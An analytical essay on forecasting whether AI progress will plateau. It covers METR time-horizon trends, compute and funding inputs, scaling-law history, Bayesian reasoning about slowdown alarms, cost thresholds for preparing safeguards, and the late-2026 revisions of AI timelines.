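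The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people and brought a second round of claims that AI was reaching a plateau. Cal Newport wrote an essay in The New Yorker titled "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" METR's measurements showed no plateau. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier, so the horizon was doubling about every six and a half months, which was slower than the recent pace but close to the long-run trend. Six months later, Opus 4.6 had about four times GPT-5's horizon on METR's newer tasks.

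Some of the scepticism in that discussion was correct. One reader compared GPT-5 with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which growth keeps accelerating, and read the scenario's curve as implying an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and the reader doubted that any model would reach four hours within the year. None did, and even in February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. It was reasonable to doubt the steepest forecast without believing in a plateau.

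Forecasters who expected growth to continue have also been wrong, mostly by underestimating it. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in mid-2029. If a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach 167 hours around mid-2027. Kwa and colleagues did note that extrapolating the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 gave a date in 2027, but they had little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

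On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra chose a higher median of 24 hours to allow for the possibility that the recent faster pace would continue, and gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, Cotra wrote that the forecast already seemed much too conservative and guessed that the longest horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

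The January median was too low, but METR's November figure of about 40 hours is close to the top of Cotra's original range and well short of the revised guess. The new tasks differ from the old ones, and newer models could still raise the figure before the year ends. But at a doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 takes nearly five months. Cotra gave too little weight to the recent acceleration in the first forecast, and probably too much weight to one model with a very wide error bar in the second.

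## Can the causes of AI progress warn of a plateau before the curve does?

The exponentials and S-curves fitted to METR's time horizons all predicted future capability from past capability. A forecaster can instead track the inputs that produce capability, mainly computing power ("compute"), algorithms, data, money and electricity, and estimate how capability depends on them. Companies plan some of these inputs years ahead. If a company cancels a data centre planned for 2028, outsiders may hear of it long before it affects any benchmark score.

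### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons. Better algorithms let a company train an equally good model with less compute, so they treat algorithms as a multiplier A on training compute C. Their main equation is

growth of horizon = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

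Growth here means the yearly rise in a quantity's natural logarithm. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. The estimate of ε is 0.454, based on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. At that value, doubling the compute raises the horizon by 37%. The estimated progress in algorithms is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.5 each year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37.

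We can use these figures to work out the effect of a compute slowdown. If the horizon doubles every seven months, its natural logarithm grows by 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62 for algorithms and compute together. Algorithms supply 1.27 of that, which leaves 1.35 for compute, or 3.9-fold growth a year. Halving the 1.35 would slow compute growth to about twofold a year. How much this would change the seven-month doubling time depends on what drives algorithmic progress.

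| What algorithmic progress depends on | Doubling time if compute growth halves | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither compute nor staff | 9 months | 14 months |
| Compute and research staff | 13 months | About 4 years |
| Compute alone | 14 months | The horizon stops growing |

The last row shows Whitfill and colleagues' main model. In it, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and ideas get harder to find. In an appendix, they add staff, which has grown about 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI, and find that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45%. The results under the three assumptions are fairly similar for a slowdown but completely different for a plateau.

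The evidence for a constant elasticity is decent but limited. On logarithmic scales, one shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the two families, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. However, there were only 30 data points, and the largest models fell slightly below the line. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, to project that models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029 as on the old trend. If the shortfall among the largest models is real, the delays would be longer.

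So far their forecast looks too slow. If the horizon had doubled every seven months after GPT-5's release, it would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026. METR's latest figure is about 40 hours, although on different tasks. Each unit of compute probably now yields more capability than it did when the researchers estimated the relationship between the two. The projected compute slowdown cannot explain the error, because it had not started yet.

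### Are the inputs slowing?

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than it was. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The slower rate is about what one would expect from quarterly chip sales that grow 2.5-fold a year, because a stock eventually grows at the same rate as the additions to it. But the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, since newer chips do this work much better than their raw speed suggests. A forecaster who counted only raw computing power would have missed much of that gain.

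The leading companies are growing faster than the industry. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's Josh You. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that number were 12, the example Epoch AI uses, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold between 2023 and 2025. If compute grew at the same rate as electricity capacity, that slowdown would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to a little over eight months.

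Money has not yet become scarcer relative to these plans, because revenue has been growing faster than spending on compute. Todd finds that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Sevilla estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to process them. This demand helps to finance new data centres, but it could also slow research by leaving fewer chips for experiments.

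### The case for a slowdown

One argument for expecting a slowdown is that reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, cannot keep growing faster than total training compute. It started with a tiny share of that compute, so companies could increase it very quickly without building more computing capacity. Suppose it takes 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold every five months, while the total grows 3.9-fold a year. Reinforcement learning would then take up all the company's training compute in about 13 months. After that, it could grow no faster than the total, so its growth would fall from about 250-fold a year to less than fourfold. If this rapid expansion caused the 2024 speed-up in capability growth, that growth should then slow towards its earlier pace.

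The arithmetic is sound, and it gives a forecaster a date that no fitted curve could. But it is hard to know the starting share and how much capability each increase adds. Josh You made the argument in May 2025 and estimated that the rapid growth could last for a year or so. Eighteen months later, METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Companies may have learned to get more from the same reinforcement learning, or some other source of progress may have replaced it. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies don't publish how they divide their compute.

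Limits on money and electricity must also slow the growth of compute eventually. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. If that grew fourfold each year, it would reach $160 billion in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and about $2.6 trillion in late 2029. If OpenAI's data centres tripled their capacity every year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, they would need about 460 gigawatts in 2030, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. Neither trend can last until 2030, but the slowdown could begin at any point in the several years before then. More efficient chips would let compute grow faster than electricity use, but probably not by enough to sustain the current pace.

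Financing could tighten sooner. Lenders and investors pay for data centres before the revenue arrives, so a fall in expected revenue can stop construction while current sales are still rising. If Anthropic's revenue began to grow more slowly than its spending on compute, the company would depend more on outside money every year.

### Can AI make up for slower compute?

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the main evidence on the other side. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A small METR team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if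 the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

METR based its public estimate on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate of the acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

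METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

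Anthropic's redactions cover the estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the parts most important for detecting a plateau. METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to share its main conclusions, so the assessment deserves considerable weight, but on these points the public has to trust METR's judgement.

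*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply all of the extra growth. Using Whitfill and colleagues' figures, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would then take nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that the required speed-up is roughly tenfold, though this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

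A company with much more productive researchers has good reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tripling progress would take 7.4 times as much labour with no extra research compute, but only three times as much if research compute also tripled. Allowing for an increase in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about training compute does not settle what AI's share is, because experiments use compute too. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of compute would also slow the part of progress that METR credits to AI.

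The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that AI assistance may not be the main cause. The 2024 speed-up was at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Anthropic may have expanded reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. This would fit the smaller figure of 1.4 for all developers, since the earlier period already included OpenAI's faster pace. METR gives different explanations for that gap, such as Anthropic's older models having scored lower than they should have.

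These explanations imply different futures, because reinforcement learning will eventually reach a limit to its late expansion, whereas AI assistance could grow as models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models make that reading hard to defend, but either cause could produce a year of faster growth.

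AI assistance might even sustain progress without any growth in compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a company with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough and also needs ever less compute for the tasks it has taken over. Each condition has its own return, and both returns must be above 1.

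| Condition | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over new tasks | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Using less compute per task | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. But this model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, whereas Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes compute is the only limit. Reality is probably somewhere in between, so a compute slowdown would be a real warning of slower progress but weak evidence of a complete stop.

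### Limits that moved

Known limits have given false alarms in AI, much as the magnetic limit did for hard disks. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as a power of compute. They also found that two of their formulas eventually contradicted each other. Compute seemed best spent on much larger models with only slightly more data, but at some point one formula would predict a lower loss than the other allowed for that much data. They estimated that the trend had to break down by around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI trained GPT-3 that year with about a third of that amount.

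The contradiction arose because the training recipe increased model size faster than data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that companies should increase both at the same rate. Their model Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that had used the same compute. OpenAI later trained GPT-4 with an estimated 20 times the compute at which the trend was supposed to fail, and had accurately predicted its loss from much smaller models.

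Scaling laws can still break. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, joins power laws together with smooth bends. With one bend, and leaving out the minimum possible loss, the formula is

loss = b × x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−gf)

Here x is compute and b is a constant. The exponent is c well before the bend at d and c + g well after it, and f sets how gradual the bend is. Suppose the exponent halves from 0.05 to 0.025, with f = 0.5. When compute is a tenth of d, the loss is only 0.01% higher than it would be without the bend. It is 0.9% higher at d and 6% higher at ten times d. The data before the bend therefore contain almost no sign of it, for the same reason that an S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

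In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues later found ceilings in reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time on training runs. Success rates followed an S-curve as compute increased, and the early part of one very long run predicted the rest well. Different training recipes had different ceilings, so a company can see a plateau coming for one recipe and sometimes avoid it by switching to another, but outsiders don't see either happen.

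Predictions of a data shortage have followed a similar pattern. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that language models would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date for public text to between 2026 and 2032, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved as useful as books and because models can learn from the same text several times. Reinforcement learning has since made models less dependent on human text in fields where a computer can check the answer.

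Chip sales are the most direct test of whether compute can warn of a plateau. Their yearly growth fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold after 2023, a drop of almost exactly half on a logarithmic scale. Someone who applied the proportional rule to chip sales would have predicted that AI progress would soon slow to half its pace, but its pace roughly doubled. Part of the error came from the choice of input, since the stock of chips and the leading companies' share of it kept growing faster than sales. The rest came from new training methods, which nobody could have detected by counting chips.

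### What would count as a warning?

A halving of growth is a useful threshold because it is large enough to matter and would roughly double the time horizon's doubling time in two of the three versions of the worked calculation. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving one means taking the square root of the yearly growth factor. The thresholds below apply this rule to the current figures.

| Input | Current or planned growth per year | Warning if growth falls below | Example |
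|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | 1.7-fold | Under $87 billion in 2027 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 2-fold | Under $20 billion in the third quarter of 2027 |
| OpenAI's data-centre capacity | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold | Under 5 gigawatts at the end of 2027 |
| AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold | A rise of under 60% in a year |

Chip sales alone should not trigger an alarm, given what happened in 2024. A fall in spending at both companies would be much more serious, especially if their planned capacity also fell and chip prices could not explain the drop. The share of compute that goes to research also matters. If total compute triples but the research share drops from 60% to 35%, research compute grows only 1.75-fold.

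These signs could appear early. OpenAI's plans for 2027 were public in 2026, and a company then needs months to turn new chips into a finished model. A cancelled project could therefore give a year or more of notice, whereas a test on the capability curve would take at least nine months to detect that growth had halved.

Progress in algorithms has no comparable public indicator. In the worked calculation, if algorithms stopped improving while compute kept growing at its usual rate, the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to more than thirteen, but nothing in the table would change. Estimates of how fast algorithms reduce the need for compute differ by a factor of ten, and the best recent evidence is in the redacted parts of METR's assessment.

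The speed-up from AI assistance is another possible indicator. Cotra points out that it has to keep growing for AI progress to stay at its faster pace, because ideas get harder to find and companies hire people no faster than before. If Anthropic's staff still reported a twelvefold speed-up in late 2027, that would be a reason to expect slower progress. Self-reports are unreliable, so repeated trials on a fixed set of research tasks would be better evidence.

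A shortage of chips is unlikely to cause a sudden plateau. If chip sales stopped growing today, the installed stock would still rise by about 92% in the first year, 48% in the second and 32% in the third, assuming nobody retired old chips. Compute growth would therefore slow over several years, giving forecasters time to notice. A sudden plateau is more likely to come from a sharp drop in how much capability improves with added compute, which forecasters would miss if they tracked only the inputs.

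## How should one plan when a plateau may come without warning?

Tracking the inputs can warn of some slowdowns, but planners will often have to act without knowing whether growth has already begun to slow. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, to work out how much an alarm, or the absence of one, should change their estimate of the probability of a slowdown.

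### Updating on an alarm, or on silence

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance that a slowdown has begun, and runs a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 such situations, growth has slowed in 100, and the test raises an alarm in 80 of those. It also raises a false alarm in 45 of the other 900. So 80 of the 125 alarms are real, and an alarm raises the chance of a slowdown from 10% to 64%. Growth has slowed in 20 of the 875 situations without an alarm, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance to about 2%.

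In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds after an alarm = odds before × power / false-alarm rate

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The alarm multiplies the odds by 16 whatever they were before. If the planner had started at 2% instead of 10%, the same alarm would raise the chance only to 25%.

A test is unlikely to detect a slowdown soon after it begins. The table applies the earlier delay formula to a halving of growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assuming that errors scatter around a line and that the planner initially gives the slowdown a 10% probability.

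| Time since the possible slowdown | Power | Chance after an alarm | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 months | 10% | 18% | 9.5% |
| 6 months | 33% | 42% | 7% |
| 9 months | 80% | 64% | 2% |

Three months without signs of a slowdown barely change a planner's estimate of the probability that one has begun. Models released in that time would have scored almost the same whether or not growth had slowed, so scores that match the old trend are weak evidence against a recent slowdown, but much stronger evidence against one that began a year or more ago.

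Some risk of an undetected slowdown always remains because the test takes time to detect one. Suppose a slowdown has a 10% chance of starting each year and the test always detects it after exactly nine months. If the test has detected nothing, there is still about an 8% chance that growth has already slowed, because a slowdown could have started in the last nine months. If shocks accumulate and the delay is 31 months, the chance is about 24%.

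### Forecasting with several curves at once

Farmer and Lafond argue that good plans need the probabilities of different outcomes, and that a single-number forecast can be dangerous when uncertainty is large. One best-fitting curve gives only a single number. For example, if a 40-hour time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 400 hours in a year, or ten weeks of full-time work.

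A mixture forecast keeps several curves and gives each one a weight, meaning a probability. The starting weights in this example are invented.

| Scenario | Horizon in November 2027 | Starting weight | Weight after a 60-hour result in March 2027 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau: growth stops now | 40 hours | 10% | 6% |
| Slowdown: doubling every 7.2 months | 130 hours | 25% | 49% |
| Continued growth: doubling every 3.6 months | 400 hours | 45% | 32% |
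| Acceleration: each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 580 hours | 20% | 14% |

The mixture gives a 65% chance of 400 hours or more and a 10% chance of no growth. Averaging the four curves would instead give about 330 hours and hide the chance of a plateau.

To update the weights, the forecaster multiplies each one by the probability of the new result under its scenario, then rescales them to add up to 100%. The predicted horizon for March is 86 hours under continued growth and 59 under the slowdown, so a result of 60 hours raises the weight on the slowdown. The last column assumes an error of 0.37 doublings, the past scatter of METR's record horizons around their trend. If the error were as large as METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implied, that weight would rise only from 25% to 28%. If capabilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues found, each new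 result should change the weights less.

### Scenarios for 2030

Governments already have scenarios of this kind. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It uses information up to October 2025 to extrapolate the length of software tasks that AI would complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030.

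| Scenario | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030 | Past example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 length | 4 hours | Airliner speed |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Doubles every 7 months | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Over a month | DNA sequencing |

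Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary, but the timing of their last scenario depends heavily on it. That scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and by 2037 with no acceleration. The nine experts they interviewed mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, but considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues also note that one scenario can follow another, such as rapid progress until 2027 and then a plateau.

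The International AI Safety Report 2026 reaches much the same conclusion. As the law firm Wiggin quotes it, progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, perhaps because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. This is not independent confirmation of the OECD's scenario paper, however. Another law firm, Trowers, says the report's four scenarios draw on the OECD's analysis, and the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* also mentions that the scenario paper contributed to the safety report. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios but only three technological paths, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off, so it has no separate category for a plateau.

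The OECD's task lengths have quickly become outdated. The paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which implies 24-hour days, so its "2 days" means roughly 48 hours of work. METR's November 2026 figure of about 40 hours is already close to that, three and a half years early, although METR used different tasks. If AI plateaued today, it would handle tasks about ten times as long as those in the stalled scenario. Planners can keep the four scenarios but should restart them from the latest measurements.

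Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, because they consider the future too uncertain. The safety report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026*. Decision-makers therefore have to estimate the probabilities themselves. For many decisions a rough estimate is enough, because the planner only needs to know whether the probability is above or below some threshold.

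### When does preparing pay?

Suppose a company will need a better system for monitoring AI agents once models can complete 400-hour projects, and the system takes a year to build. If growth continues, the company has to start now. If it builds the system and progress stops, it wastes $10 million. If it waits and progress continues, it suffers $90 million of damage before the system is ready. The table shows how much more each choice costs than the best choice in hindsight.

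| | Needed in a year | Not needed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 0 | $10 million |
| Wait | $90 million | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the company will need the system in a year, N the cost of preparing needlessly and D the damage from being late. Preparing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × N, and waiting has an expected cost of p × D. Preparing is cheaper when

p × D > (1 − p) × N, which means p > N / (N + D)

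Here the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. In the example mixture, continued growth and acceleration have a combined weight of 65%, so the company should prepare. Waiting would cost $58.5 million on average, while preparing would cost $3.5 million.

Even an alarm would not change this decision. If it raised the chance of a slowdown to 64%, the chance that growth was still on its old trend would be 36%, well above the 10% threshold. The table also overstates the waste in a slowdown. At half the current pace, models would reach 400 hours in two years, so the company would have the system a year early but would still use it.

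Someone ordering data-centre capacity may have a very different threshold. If excess capacity would cost $60 million and a shortage $40 million, the larger order is worthwhile only if the chance of continued growth is above 60%. The same alarm lowers that chance from 90% to 36%, so the company should cut its order. A company could reasonably build the monitoring system and also order fewer chips.

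The damage from being late is usually the hardest number to estimate. If the monitoring system would prevent only half of the $90 million, the threshold rises to 18%. If being late could cost $900 million, the threshold falls to about 1%, and evidence of a slowdown would almost never be strong enough to justify waiting.

### Plans that act on agreed signals

A planner can also decide in advance how to respond to certain events. Planners use this approach, called adaptive policy pathways, to deal with rising seas. They choose some actions for the near term and keep others ready, then agree on what to monitor and which values should trigger a change. In an example from Auckland Council in New Zealand, once floods become more frequent than an agreed threshold, the council takes additional or different action before the damage reaches a level it has decided to avoid.

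AI companies make similar promises, often called if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place or stop. Such a promise requires little of the company while the capability is far away, and if progress plateaus before reaching it, the company never has to pay for the safeguards.

The trigger has to come early enough to leave time to measure the model, make a decision and prepare. For a capability that grows exponentially,

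trigger = level where the safeguard is needed / 2^(total delay / doubling time)

Suppose again that the need arises at 400 hours, and that testing a model and reaching a decision take two months. The table gives the horizon at which the company should start preparing.

| Time to prepare | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 27 hours | 104 hours |
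| 4 months | 126 hours | 224 hours |

At the current pace, a company that needs a year to prepare should have started when the horizon was 27 hours, about two months before it reached 40. If it does some of the design work in advance and cuts the remaining preparation to four months, it can wait until the horizon reaches 126 hours. This early work is valuable when a plateau is possible, because it lets the company put off most of the spending until the need is clearer. If the measured horizon could be too low by a factor of two, the company should halve every threshold for starting.

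An if-then commitment should state how much doubt about whether a threshold has been crossed is enough to trigger action, because a company that waits until it is sure will usually act late. Anthropic, for example, has an early-warning threshold for AI doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up at less than twofold, while a confidential version gave a central estimate slightly under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential version, and no available measurement can reliably tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those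 models had already crossed the threshold.

Detection delay matters more for the opposite decision, to stop preparing or cancel an order because progress has slowed. Suppose a company signs a two-year contract for computing capacity and may cancel part of it during the first six months. If a halving of growth takes nine months to detect, that right is almost useless. A right to cancel during the first year would help with slowdowns that began in the first three months. If the delay is 31 months, neither right would help, and shorter contracts would be better.

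The first response to an alarm should be cheap and reversible, such as running extra evaluations or delaying the next order, because the alarm may be false. A quarterly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in three years, if the results are independent. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the chance of a slowdown from 64% to 97% and could justify a larger change.

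### Short timelines or long ones?

People who try to reduce the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether to concentrate on the possibility that it arrives very soon. The case for concentrating is that work to prepare for a 2027 arrival must be done before then, whereas if progress is slower, there will be more time, more people and better information. The case for spreading effort is that some useful work, such as training researchers or negotiating treaties, takes many years. If everyone prepares for an early arrival and progress then plateaus, that work will not have been done.

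*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that there is a decent chance that transformative AI is decades away. Even the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of that year, put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at no more than 95%. The essay adds that one team member, Daniel Kokotajlo, is much more hopeful about futures in which superintelligence arrives after 2030. That could mean that work on long timelines is more likely to succeed, which is a reason to prioritize it, or that those futures need less help, which is a reason to prioritize shorter timelines.

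Suppose an urgent project would prevent two units of harm if advanced AI arrives soon, a slow project would prevent one unit if it arrives late, and neither would help otherwise. If p is the chance of an early arrival, the urgent project is better when 2p > 1 − p, or when p is above one third. Two people who put p at 40% and 60% would therefore both choose the urgent project, despite their disagreement about timelines. But the first few people on a project usually each achieve more than the hundredth does, so a large community should fund both kinds of work even when p is well above one third.

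Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, rejects plans that assume critical events will not happen in 2027, and plans that assume they will but have no fallback. This is sensible advice for an unpredictable plateau. How many resources to give each possibility still depends on the probabilities and on how much good the work would do.

### The forecast revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported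 only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence.

A much larger change came less than three months later. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would rather keep than the best human researchers. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

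The main reason was METR's assessment of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
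| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only runs of the group's model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since all five methods rely on evidence from or about Anthropic. The last one also assumes that the 1.7-fold estimate is correct. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Suppose METR's method would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it were not. The report would then raise the probability of a real speed-up from 4% to only 40%. The 4% figure was probably too low, since Lifland and colleagues now think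 their model was wrong, though they have not settled on why. But when a trusted model assigns a result a very low probability, the forecaster should consider errors in the measurement as well as in the model.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people revised their forecasts too quickly. METR's evidence concerns AI research, but superintelligence also requires progress in fields where data may be much harder to collect. Extra computing power for experiments could explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers seven times as fast, a figure from an earlier calculation that attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If it did, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models.

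If output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a sevenfold speed-up is worth 49 times as many people, which gives the 98%. In an OpenAI survey of its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest models. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But the survey compared the latest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the full speed-up must be larger. Tadepalli also expects it to be higher than 1.3, though not by much.

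Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier is further evidence against the revision. If better internal models were giving Anthropic and OpenAI a rapidly growing advantage, a company that had fallen behind should have found it hard to catch up. Naam adds that the original *AI 2027* scenario implied task lengths more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google see in their own work. Mowshowitz thinks the revision goes in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He suspects that many people were reacting to evidence they should have acted on months earlier.

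Lifland and colleagues responded to their new forecast by calling for an urgent pause or substantial slowing of frontier development, ideally across the industry and then by international agreement. Their group, the AI Futures Project, says it had already published its long-term plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July and its proposals for pacing American developers on 5 August, when its timelines were still longer. Having both ready let the group respond quickly, but a government cannot rewrite its laws every time a forecast moves by a year. It could instead pass a law whose requirements take effect when independent evaluators measure a stated level of capability. The public would need to be able to check those measurements, but the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic largely prevent this.
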